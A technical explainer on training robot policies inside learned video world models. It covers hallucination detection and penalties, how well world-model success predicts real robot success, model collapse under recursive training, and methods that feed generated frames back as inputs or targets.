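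### Lowering the reward for suspicious videos

Collecting new robot attempts takes time, so Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried to detect hallucinations during practice. They replayed recorded actions in a world model and compared the generated frames with what really happened, measuring image quality and differences in image content, depth and motion. They used these measurements to compute a hallucination score between 0 and 1, then trained a network to predict the score without seeing the real outcome.

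To check the detector, people labelled 50 short generated videos and judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. Given a random pair of one hallucinated and one faithful video, the detector scores the hallucinated one higher about 94 per cent of the time. Using low image quality as the warning sign identified the hallucinated video only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. In this small sample, the hallucinated videos tended to have better image quality, so rejecting low-quality videos would mostly have removed faithful ones.

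During policy training, Chen and colleagues multiply the reward R by 1 − αH, where H is the predicted hallucination score and α sets how strong the penalty is. With α = 0.3, an apparent success with H = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.85 instead of 1.

GRPO can cancel this penalty because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one rollout in a group of eight earns any reward, its advantage is about 2.65 however much the penalty reduces that reward. The penalty makes a difference only if the group also contains other successes. In a group with one clean success worth 1, a suspicious one worth 0.85 and six failures, the two successes have advantages of about 1.91 and 1.54, so training favours the clean one but still reinforces the suspicious one. MOPO subtracts its penalty instead, so an uncertain success can end up with a lower reward than a certain failure.

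Across three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO averaged 63.7 per cent success, compared with 48.7 for imitation, 56.8 for WMPO and 60.9 for WoVR without the refresh. The hallucination score raised success by 8.0 points on the Spatial tasks and 2.6 on the Object tasks, but lowered it on the Goal tasks from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent. With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks reached 66.2 per cent. The best penalty therefore varies by task, and finding it requires tests in the real environment.

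The size of these gains also depends on how researchers implement the methods. Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR reached 49.6 per cent on the Object tasks, while Zhou and colleagues report 76.2 per cent without the refresh. Both started from almost the same success rate. On a physical robot, the imitating policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

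### Copying only the successes

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternately improved a policy and a world model, without GRPO. In each of two rounds, a real Franka arm made 50 attempts at each of five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping snacks into a bowl. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on these attempts and used it to generate 500 imagined ones per task. They then trained the policy to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

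They also measured false success directly by replaying recorded actions in the world model for 50 clips in which the robot touched an object, 30 of which had succeeded in reality and 20 of which had failed. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. With the policy's own attempts added to the training data, it showed only one failure as a success, and it reproduced 26 of the 30 real successes, down from 28.

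Even a low rate of false success matters when engineers search many simulated attempts for a success. For examples in which the real robot failed, Guo and colleagues generate 15 attempts in the world model from the same starting frame to find one that works. If all 15 would fail in reality and the model independently turned one failure in 20 into a success, the chance of at least one false success would be 54 per cent. At 11 in 20, it would be practically certain. The researchers reduce this risk with a reward model that accepts a video only when its confidence in success is high enough, but it can still accept a video that convincingly shows a success that wouldn't have happened.

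Imitation probably limits the damage from each error, because a false success is just one example among many and doesn't get the large weight that GRPO gives to a rare success. But the policy doesn't learn from the failures.

Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. A policy that imitated only the real successes, without the imagined attempts, scored 11.6 points lower, so most of the improvement came from the real attempts. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, leaving out the real successes or halving the number of imagined attempts made the result worse.

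### Does success in the model predict success on the robot?

Engineers also use video world models to compare finished policies without physical trials. *WorldGym* (2025) introduced an evaluation procedure that several later projects use. The policy starts from a recorded frame and chooses its actions from generated frames, and a vision-language model then judges the result. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats this evaluation with newer world models on 17 tasks, with ten starting frames each. Its judge receives only the first, middle and last frames of a 40-frame video, so it may not detect whether a cube rose because the robot's fingers were holding it.

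*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses WorldGym to train policies before testing them on real arms. The judge rates each video five times, and the majority verdict is used. If each verdict were independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But all five verdicts are based on the same video, so if it shows a hallucinated lift, the judge may wrongly rate it a success every time.

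Researchers usually judge such tests by the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 if the two form a rising straight line when plotted against each other. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes another measure, which counts pairs of policies that the test ranks in the wrong order and gives more weight to pairs whose real success rates differ widely.

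Some of the correlations are high. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task. On the same comparison, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano scored 0.67 and Ctrl-World, the model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned, 0.33. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trained its world model on a robot's own undirected play, reports 0.88 across 18 policies, with 20 real trials for each. Training on recordings of people playing with the robot's controls gave the worst predictions, perhaps because people moved the robot in ways that the policies did not.

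*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.983 across six policies, but in an easier test. The world model received the actions each policy had already chosen, so an error in the generated video could not change what the policy did next.

A world model's success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be too high. Without recordings of failures, the line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results predicts 18 per cent success for a policy that always fails in reality, and 79 per cent for one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Adding failures lowers the first prediction to about 11 per cent. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared generated videos with a simulator. The baseline model turned failed grasps into successes, most noticeably for policies with low success rates. An improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage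 points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were generally easier in both tested world models than on the real robot, although each policy had only five real attempts per task.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested seven world models in more than 324,000 rollouts and found that their reliability as policy evaluators depends on their training data, their memory and how they represent actions. These tests can show which world model is better for comparing policies trained elsewhere.

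Success rates in a world model are a weaker guide to real performance when the policy was trained in that same model than when it was trained elsewhere, because training favours behaviour that succeeds more often in the model than in reality. In WoVR's experiments, the gap between imagined and real success grew as the policy changed, even though the world model stayed the same. A correlation between imagined and real success measured before training would not have revealed this gap.

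*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) proposes a way to compare world models as training environments for robot policies. Each world model and its reward model learn from simulator recordings, then stay fixed while a policy trains with them. The trained policy then attempts the tasks in the original simulator, and its success there measures how useful the world model was for training. Tests on a physical robot are separate from this comparison.

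## Is learning from imagined experience the same process as model collapse?

Learning from imagined experience usually differs from model collapse. In model collapse, each new generative model learns from the output of earlier ones, so it also learns their errors. A standard Dreamer world model learns only from recordings of the real environment, however long a policy trains inside it. The policy and the value function do learn from generated experience, so their training more closely resembles model collapse.

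### How model collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. In early model collapse, the models lose information about the tails of the distribution, its rare cases. In late model collapse, they converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety.

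The main cause of model collapse is that every training set is finite. Suppose a cube tips over in one of every 200 pushes, and a model has learned this rate correctly. If it generates 100 pushes to train the next model, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them shows the cube tipping over. If none does, the next model may give tipping a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it from generated data. A network that can't represent the distribution exactly, or a biased training method, can add further errors, including predictions of outcomes that never happen.

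Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model, which they first trained further on Wikipedia text. They gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from that text, had it generate the next 64, and trained the next generation on these continuations. When they kept none of the original data, later generations predicted real text less well. When they kept a random 10 per cent of it, performance degraded only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Every continuation started from real text, much as a Dreamer rollout starts from a recorded state, so real starting points alone did not prevent the decline.

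### A worked example with one quantity

Suppose the arm nudges the cube, which slides 5 centimetres on average with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, following a normal distribution. A model learns the distribution from 100 real nudges and generates 100 imagined ones. The next model learns only from those, and so on. Each model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. For n samples with average x̄, the estimated variance is

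σ̂² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / n

The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so the expected variance estimate is only (n − 1)/n times the variance of that distribution, or 0.99 times for 100 samples. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 centimetres. If the mean stayed at 5 centimetres, the frequency of slides of more than 7 centimetres would fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100.

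Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. A variance that rises by 50 per cent and then falls by 50 per cent ends at 75 per cent of its starting value, so random rises and falls of equal percentage produce a decline. With 100 samples per generation, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36 per cent of its original level after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at that original level. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that measures of average error can miss collapse.

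A distribution with two peaks can collapse too. If the cube either stops short or slides far, the model might keep both outcomes but lose the variation around each. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that this variation shrinks to zero with probability 1 in a simple mixture of two normal distributions.

Selecting samples makes variety disappear much faster. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained successive image generators on their predecessors' output. Faint cross-hatching in generated faces became more visible with each generation, and by the tenth generation a diffusion model's handwritten digits were illegible. When the researchers favoured typical, high-quality samples, quality held up better, but variety disappeared sooner. In the Gaussian version of their loop, drawing samples with 70 per cent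 of the fitted variance multiplies the expected variance by 0.7 per generation, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original after ten. Keeping only the imagined rollouts in which the cube rises also selects samples, though for success rather than typicality.

### What happens when real data remain

Alemohammad and colleagues found that keeping a fixed set of real images alongside the generated ones slowed the decline in quality and variety but didn't stop it. Adding enough fresh real images in every generation did stop it. The eventual quality then didn't depend on how good the first model was, and modest amounts of generated data could even help.

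Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about data that accumulate. They compared training the next generation only on newly generated data with training it on that data plus everything collected so far, including the original real data.

They derived exact results for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation contributes T data points, whose values contain random noise of variance σ². If the new data replace the old, the expected squared error of the nth model is

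σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. With d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, both errors start at 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 with replacement and 0.16 with accumulation. The ith batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. Without the old data, the error grows without limit even if each generation trains on a fully synthetic set that grows in proportion to n, because the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

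Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories and in diffusion models of molecules. In variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and reconstruct them, accumulating data only slowed the rise in error. Generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses.

The two teams disagree partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required the error to grow without limit, read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

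The sliding cube can also count as collapse under one definition but not another. If the variance estimate divides by n − 1, the expected squared distance between the fitted and true distributions grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean wanders, not because rare slides disappear. If the estimate divides by n, the distance never exceeds twice the original variance, although the fitted variance shrinks to zero even faster.

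Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely for language models trained on web data, because old real data remain available, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. In one simple model they examine, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples per generation, so total collapse could take very many generations with large datasets. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic. They describe collapse as generally irreversible and say that even a small share of generated data can cause it. For a robotics team, the distinction between replacing and keeping old data is more useful, because the team controls its own recordings.

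Adding new real data doesn't fully compensate for overwriting old real data. In *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), the newest language model rewrote the whole dataset at each stage, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of new real text. The share of real text fell from 100 to about 15 per cent over six stages, and the researchers could not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six.

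Systems may also contain several models that train one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent them as a network with an arrow from each source of data to each learner. A stable source can be real data or a model that has stopped changing, such as a frozen world model. A model is unstable if no stable source reaches it, even indirectly, and collapse depends on whether a learner receives data from an unstable model. In their example, a model that learns from a stable source is still exposed to collapse because it also learns from a model that learns only from itself. A stable source can still be inaccurate, however, and the theory assumes that all the models are learning the same distribution, but a policy isn't learning the distribution that the world model learns.

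### Comparing the four kinds of feedback

The four kinds of feedback in agent training differ in what training changes and in how much the real environment constrains it.

| Feedback | What training changes | Training data | Link to reality | Does error carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model reads its own predictions | Nothing | None | Recorded starting state | No, it ends with the rollout |
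| Policy learns from imagined rollouts | Policy and value function | Generated experience | Recorded starting states and a world model fitted to recordings | Yes, into the policy and value function |
| Policy chooses the next real data | World model | Real recordings | Real outcome of every action | Only through gaps in the recordings |
| Generated data train the world model | World model | Generated data, sometimes mixed with recordings | Any recordings that remain | Yes, into the next world model |

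### Drift within a rollout

A world model that takes its own predictions as input can drift badly without any change to its weights, whereas model collapse involves retraining. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for a fixed language model that repeatedly processes its own output. The model's sentences can even become more varied, unlike in the usual accounts of model collapse. Ott (2025) uses the term "context collapse", in a paper of that name, for the deterioration of a model's context during a long generation, so "collapse" now refers to decay both with and without retraining.

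Dreamer 3 never adds its imagined rollouts to the recordings that train its world model. If a cube is floating by the tenth imagined step, later versions of the world model aren't trained to reproduce that mistake.

In the sliding cube example, suppose the arm makes 100 new real nudges in each round, and the model is refitted to all the recordings so far. After 100 rounds it has 10,000 real samples, and the expected maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 99.99 per cent of the true variance. The policy could practise on a million imagined nudges between rounds without changing this figure. A Dreamer world model starts each round from its previous weights, so old mistakes can persist until training on recordings corrects them, but its training targets still come from real recordings.

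### Searching for errors and losing rare cases

The policy learns from generated data, so it can inherit the world model's mistakes. But the mechanism differs from the one in the Gaussian example, where rare cases disappear because random samples miss them. Policy training instead favors actions that the world model overrates, many of which are rare. The policy can therefore end up in situations that the world model's training data doesn't cover, whereas a collapsing model usually drifts towards its most common outcomes.

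Another difference is that more samples slow model collapse but can worsen learning from imagined experience. If each generation of the cube model learned from 10,000 samples instead of 100, its expected variance would still be 99 per cent of the original after 100 generations. But a policy that tries more imagined grips is more likely to settle on an overrated one, and this can happen in a single round of practice, without training a second world model.

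Fresh real data help in both cases, but for different reasons. New samples of any ordinary nudge restore some of the lost variation in the cube model. To correct an error the policy exploits, engineers usually need recordings of the current policy, as WoVR's comparison of old-policy and new-policy attempts showed.

The value function is the part of the agent that most resembles model collapse, because it learns from its own predictions. An old error can therefore become part of a new training target. In the regression example, when new data replaces old data, nothing shrinks the old errors and they add up without limit, but in the value function the discount shrinks them. If every estimate starts 1 too high and the rewards are correct, one exact update of all states leaves an excess of γ, and n updates leave γⁿ. With Dreamer's γ of 0.997, the excess falls to about 0.05 after 1,000 updates.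 If each update also adds a new error, the total can grow large but has a limit, like the bias from Dreamer's 15-step targets.

This protection works only if training can correct each state's value without disturbing the others. It fails for the edge-of-reach states that Sims and colleagues studied. The runaway value estimates for these states came from a feedback loop, as model collapse does, although this loop inflates values instead of removing variety. In one test, supplying correct values for those few states stopped the loop, much as keeping a small amount of real data can stabilise a generative model.

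A policy that imitates its own successful attempts is even closer to model collapse, because it is a generative model of actions and each version learns from a selected part of the previous version's output. VLAW trained a robot policy this way for two rounds, with real successes also in the training data. Repeating the process could reduce the variety of grips, even if every imagined success were accurate. Some narrowing is intended, since the arm should stop trying grips that fail, but it might also lose grips that would be useful for another cube.

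### When the policy narrows the next real dataset

A policy also shapes the world model through the real data it collects. In those recordings, the probability of an action a followed by a next state s′ from state s is

π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The policy sets the first factor, but the real environment sets the second, which is what the world model has to learn. In model collapse, an earlier model's estimate takes the place of P. Here, P stays real, so the recordings may show few tilted grips, but those they do show have their true outcomes. (If the camera hides part of the scene, the separation is less clean, because the model may use the policy's habits to guess what it can't see.)

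Rare cases can still disappear, much as they do in early model collapse. Suppose the world model underrates the tilted grip, and the policy uses it in 10 per cent of attempts in the first round and half as often in each round after that. With 100 real attempts per round, the fifth round will probably contain no tilted grips. A world model trained only on the newest recordings would then have no examples to preserve what it had learned about that grip. Xie and Hu use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of earlier knowledge when a model trains on something new, and they distinguish it from model collapse, which comes from learning from generated data.

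Keeping every recording preserves the examples, but their expected number never exceeds 20, no matter how many rounds follow. If those 20 are too few to correct the model's low estimate, the policy keeps avoiding the grip. Sutton's Dyna agents missed their shortcut in the same way, although their recordings were all accurate. A neglected action can return to the dataset as soon as the agent tries it, unlike a case lost from a fully synthetic loop.

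### When generated data train the world model

The results on retained data apply most directly when engineers retrain a world model on its own rollouts, because the imagined outcomes then serve as training targets. Replacing the robot's recordings with generated video is riskier than adding generated video to them, and collecting new recordings reduces the risk further.

However, the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived assumes that errors in new batches are random and average zero. Imagined rollouts from a trained policy may violate this assumption. If the policy exploits a false lift, that lift can appear in thousands of rollouts, which then enter the training set as apparent successes.

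In the regression model, suppose each new generated batch overstates the chance of a lift by half a percentage point more than the current model does. If each batch replaces the earlier data, the error after 100 generations is about 50 points. If the data accumulate, the ith batch shifts the model only 1/i as much, so the error is 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 2.1 points. This sum grows without limit as generations are added, so accumulation slows the growth of a consistent bias but can't stop it.

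Fresh recordings do set a limit. If real data make up a fraction ρ of each new training set, and newly generated data make up the rest, the error changes from e to (1 − ρ)(e + b) in each generation and approaches

b(1 − ρ)/ρ

If the bias b is half a point, the error's limit is half a point when half the data are real and 4.5 points when a tenth are. With accumulation, the error would take about 12,000 generations to reach 4.5 points, so for a project that retrains only a few times, keeping the old recordings may matter more than whether the error eventually has a limit. These figures assume that b is constant. If the policy finds larger errors after each round, b grows, and a fixed share of real data no longer guarantees a limit.

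## What happens when generated experience is fed back into the world model?

The result depends on whether generated frames become the world model's inputs or its targets. Suppose a generated frame shows a cube a centimetre too far left. Engineers can give the model this frame as input and the real next frame as the target, which teaches it to recover from the mistake and usually reduces drift. If the generated frame is the target, the model learns to make the mistake, so errors can pass from one model to the next.

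### Mixing real and generated inputs

A sequence model normally trains on real histories, but in use it has to continue from its own output. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) reduced this mismatch in networks that generate one token at a time. For each token in a training sentence, the network receives the true previous token with probability p, and otherwise receives a token it has generated itself. The target is always the true next token.

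An untrained network's output is close to random, so p starts near 1 and falls during training. One schedule sets p = k/(k + exp(i/k)) after i updates. With k = 1,000, p starts at 99.9 per cent and falls to 50 per cent after about 6,900 updates.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on photograph captioning, using BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written captions. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that always received its own tokens scored only 11.2, so the real inputs were still essential. Replacing the network's own words with random ones gave a score of 29.2. Some of the benefit therefore came from training on bad inputs of any kind, but most of it depended on training on the network's own mistakes.

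### Using the recording as the correction

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, applied a similar idea to physical systems. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, trains a model on recorded steps, then runs it on its own predictions from the start of each recording. Each predicted state becomes a new training input, with the recorded state at the next time step as its target. The method adds these pairs to the original data, trains a new model and repeats the process. Finally, it keeps the model with the lowest error on a separate set of recordings.

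An alternative is to put the real system into the predicted state and record what happens, but this fails if that state is impossible. Venkatraman (2017) gives the example of a pendulum on a one-metre string. A flawed model may place the weight off the circle that the string allows, and no experiment can start there. The existing recording can still show where the weight should be next.

Suppose a real cube moves 1 centimetre per step, through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 1.2 after the first step. The new training pair maps 1.2 to 2, although a real cube at 1.2 would move to 2.2. If the data contain both pairs equally often, a model that minimises squared error predicts 2.1. The rollout's error then shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 in one step instead of persisting, but the model's prediction for a real cube at 1.2 is now off by 0.1. In terms of the earlier bounds, the method can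 lower the growth factor L while raising the one-step error ε.

Venkatraman's measurements show a similar trade. The one-step loss on the growing dataset first rose and then levelled off, while errors over whole rollouts fell:

| Simulated system | Rollout error, ordinary training | Rollout error, Data as Demonstrator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.0 | 3.32 | 44.7% |
| Cart and pole | 19.7 | 8.46 | 57.1% |
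| Helicopter | 44.2 | 25.3 | 42.8% |

These figures come from a form of kernel regression. With random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, the reduction was 34.7 per cent for the cart and pole but only 0.33 per cent for the helicopter. The gains on videos of natural scenes also varied widely.

For certain linear models, the method is guaranteed to produce, after enough rounds, at least one model whose total error grows at most in proportion to the length of the rollout, rather than exponentially. The guarantee is useful only if a single model can fit both the recordings and the corrections, which is impossible when the two contradict each other too strongly. The proof also assumes new recordings in every round, whereas the experiments reused the same ones.

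Venkatraman then tested whether better rollouts led to better control. In one experiment, a controller had to make a simulated helicopter hover. Two versions of the system retrained the model on new flights collected with the latest controller, and one also used Data as Demonstrator. Its corrections greatly reduced a combined penalty for how far the helicopter strayed and how much control it used. Venkatraman limited the corrections to shorter stretches of each flight, partly because a controller acts on every prediction and an early mistake can be disastrous for an unstable machine.

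### A model that cleans up after itself

The rise in one-step error need not hurt an agent. Talvitie showed this in 2014 in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, using a golf game on a screen 20 pixels wide and 3 high. The player has one shot, which knocks down a wall, bounces back off the left edge and then rolls towards a pit. A cover slides back and forth over the pit, and the player earns a reward of 1 if the cover is in place when the ball arrives.

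Talvitie deliberately limited the model by having it predict each pixel from a patch seven pixels wide, when perfect prediction needs nine. The patch around a pixel next to the ball is therefore too narrow to show whether the ball is about to bounce off the wall, and the model sometimes wrongly turns that pixel black. No recording contains a stray black pixel, so the model makes further errors in response, and soon the ball can't be distinguished from the specks filling the screen.

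Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, replaces some of the recent frames in a recorded history with frames sampled from the model, then trains the model to predict the real next frame. The model still produces stray pixels after this training, but it has learned to turn a lone black pixel white.

At each step, the agent simulated 50 rollouts for each action and took the action with the higher average return. With models trained only on real frames, it did no better than an agent that acted at random. With hallucinated replay, it played almost perfectly, even though the models' one-step predictions were no more accurate and in one version were much worse. The best version replaced one of the two latest frames. Replacing the whole recent history with a longer rollout worked less well, perhaps because long rollouts from a half-trained model are too noisy to learn from.

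The benefit of hallucinated replay depended on the model's limitation. When Talvitie widened the patches to nine pixels, ordinary training also led to good play, and hallucinated replay slowed learning. Delaying the replay by 50 episodes removed nearly all of this disadvantage.

### When the real target is the wrong correction

Talvitie warns against using hallucinated replay, as described, in random environments. Suppose a cube is balanced on the edge of a table, and in the recording it stays there. A perfect model might instead sample a frame in which the cube falls. Although that frame is valid, pairing it with the recorded next frame would wrongly teach the model that a cube on the floor jumps back onto the table.

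Random measurement noise is an exception. If the camera adds new speckle to each frame and the speckle doesn't affect the cube, the model can sample different speckle without contradicting the next frame. Data as Demonstrator also matches a generated state to a recording by time alone, so it should have the same trouble with the cube on the edge.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* later analysed hallucinated replay mathematically. Its error bound relates an agent's performance more closely to the model's ability to correct itself than to the model's one-step error. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) extended the approach to the reward model, which has to score states that the real environment never produces, such as a cube sunk halfway into the table. The resulting algorithm's performance guarantees don't assume that a perfect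 model can be learned, but they again apply only to deterministic environments.

### Self Forcing and whole videos

In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained video generators on their own rollouts. The generator produces a complete short video, using its own earlier frames as the history for each new one. Training then compares the statistics of its videos with those of a reference distribution, without matching any particular recorded frame.

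In the main version, two other diffusion networks supply the correction. One is a large, already trained video model that stands in for real video. The other keeps learning from the generator's latest output. Both receive a noisy copy of the generated video and estimate the clean one, and the generator moves its video by

(estimate of the trained video model) − (estimate of the network that learns from the generator)

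Suppose the generator's colours have drifted, and a pixel that should have a red value of 0.70 has reached 0.90. The trained model estimates 0.70, and the other network, which has adapted to the drifted colours, estimates 0.85. The first estimate minus the second is −0.15, so training lowers the red value.

This comparison avoids the problem with the balanced cube. If the generated cube falls, the trained video model only assesses whether the fall looks plausible in a video, so the generated video doesn't have to match a recording in which the cube stayed put. But the correction is only as good as the trained video model. This stage of training uses no real videos, so if that model often shows objects passing through each other, the generator can learn to do the same.

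Training on complete rollouts would normally take too much memory. *Solaris* (2026), which presents a multiplayer world model for Minecraft, explains how Self Forcing avoids this. For each training video, the program picks one denoising step at random, stops every frame there and calculates the update through that step alone. It also doesn't trace the update back through earlier frames, which Huang and colleagues say may limit what the model learns about long-range connections.

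Self Forcing compares its training method with models that learned from histories taken from the training videos. VBench, the score in the table, combines visual quality with how well a video matches its text prompt, and higher is better. Each model generated either three compressed frames at a time or one. Generating one at a time feeds predictions back more often, which gives errors more chances to build up.

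| Training method | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean supplied history | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Noisy supplied history (diffusion forcing) | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Clean supplied history, same correction as Self Forcing | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Noisy supplied history, same correction as Self Forcing | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Self Forcing lost almost no points when predictions were fed back more often, while the other methods lost 2 to 6. The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because those models received the same kind of correction but had histories from different sources.

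These videos lasted about five seconds. Huang and colleagues report that quality still declines when the generator runs much longer than it did in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring have appeared even in models trained on their own histories, so unfamiliar inputs aren't the only cause of drift. The generators in this experiment took text prompts rather than actions as input, so the scores don't show whether a gripper's movement would have the right effect, or whether a policy would learn more from such a model.

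### Learning long steps from short ones

Dreamer 4's world model does use its own output as a target, but only when it learns to replace short denoising steps with longer ones. Hafner and colleagues choose the step size d at random from 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to a smallest size. At the smallest size, the target is the recorded frame. At every larger size, the network takes two steps of size d/2 from a noisy version of that frame. If their velocities are b′ and b″, the target for the long step is

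v = (b′ + b″)/2

For the pixel with a noise value of 0.2 and a clean value of 0.8, two steps of size 1/4 with velocities of 0.60 and 0.56 would lead to 0.49. The target velocity for a single step of size 1/2 is their average, 0.58, which also leads to 0.49. The correct value at that point is 0.50, so the target passes the short steps' error of 0.01 on to the long step.

However, the error can build up over only a limited number of rounds. Suppose the smallest step is 1/64, its velocity error is at most e, and each doubling of the step size adds at most δ because the network copies its target imperfectly. Dreamer 4 generates frames with steps of 1/4, four doublings up, so the error is at most e + 4δ if we ignore the effect of a wrong first half-step on the second. More training doesn't add doublings, and the recorded frames correct the smallest steps throughout training. Hafner and colleagues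 also point out that the targets for long steps contain no randomness, which makes them easier to learn than the targets from recorded video.

### Rehearsing games without the recordings

An agent that learns one task after another may not have room to keep every recording, so its world model is prone to catastrophic forgetting of earlier tasks. In *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal*, Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly (2019) had the model generate examples of earlier tasks and trained it on those along with the new recordings. In this method, called generative replay, the generated frames serve as both inputs and targets, unlike in hallucinated replay.

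The experiment used three Atari games and a world model with the same basic design as Ha and Schmidhuber's. The model trained on each game three times, in random order, for a total of nine training periods. After each period, saved copies of the world model and controller generated 1,000 imagined rollouts. The next period's training data combined these rollouts with recordings of that period's game, drawn from a set of 900 per game. The model therefore trained on generated data in eight consecutive periods. Each imagined rollout began from a random code instead of a recorded frame.

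Ketz and colleagues repeated the experiment with the games in ten orders. Models that rehearsed had consistently lower prediction error on held-out recordings than models that trained only on the current game, and the advantage lasted through the repeated periods. The controller also learned from the imagined rollouts by matching the action probabilities of its saved copy, and Ketz and colleagues report that it could keep learning across games this way.

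A world model can therefore train on its own rollouts for eight rounds and still perform better than without them. But the baseline was a model that forgets, and a model that kept all its recordings might have done much better. The model also received real recordings of each game twice more after that game's first period, which gave it a chance to correct errors from rehearsal. The encoder that turns frames into codes had already learned from all three games, so it was not trained in the loop.

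Rehearsal could still lose rare events between those returns, as in early model collapse. An event that happens in one rollout out of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a set of 1,000 imagined rollouts. If the next model is trained on that set and generates another 1,000 rollouts, the chance that the event has disappeared rises to 53 per cent, even if each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set.

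The overall share of real data can hide this risk. In Ketz and colleagues' experiment, roughly half the rollouts available in each period were real, but these all showed the current game, so the data for earlier games were entirely generated. The theory of replacing and accumulating data suggests that saving even a few real recordings of each earlier game would help.

### Generated data for the policy

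Many systems that add generated data to a training set don't retrain the generator on it. Synthetic Experience Replay (SynthER), which Cong Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a diffusion model on the steps an agent has recorded. The diffusion model then generates new steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the agent's policy and value function learn from a mixture of real and generated steps. Each step is generated independently of the others, as in Sutton's Dyna, so errors don't compound over a rollout. A false reward can still make the value function less accurate, but the diffusion model continues to learn from the real steps.

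DreamGen, from 2025, does something similar with video. It adapts a video generator to a particular robot and uses it to generate videos of the robot performing tasks. A second network infers which actions would have produced the movements, and a policy learns to imitate those actions. DreamGen is a data engine in Wu and colleagues' sense because the policy doesn't act inside the model while the video is being generated. A video of a hallucinated lift may mislead the policy, but it isn't used to train the video generator.

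Either system could become a feedback loop if engineers stored generated and real data together without labels and later trained a new generator on all of it. Labeling each item as real or generated would be enough to let them use only real data as the generator's targets.

### The test that would settle the question

A direct test of model collapse in world models would start by training a world model on one set of recordings. Researchers would then train a policy inside this model, use the rollouts to train the next world model, and repeat the process for several generations. They would replace the recordings with rollouts in some runs, add the rollouts to the recordings in others, and in a third group also add new recordings from the robot. After each generation, they would measure the model's error on held-out recordings and the policy's return in the real environment.

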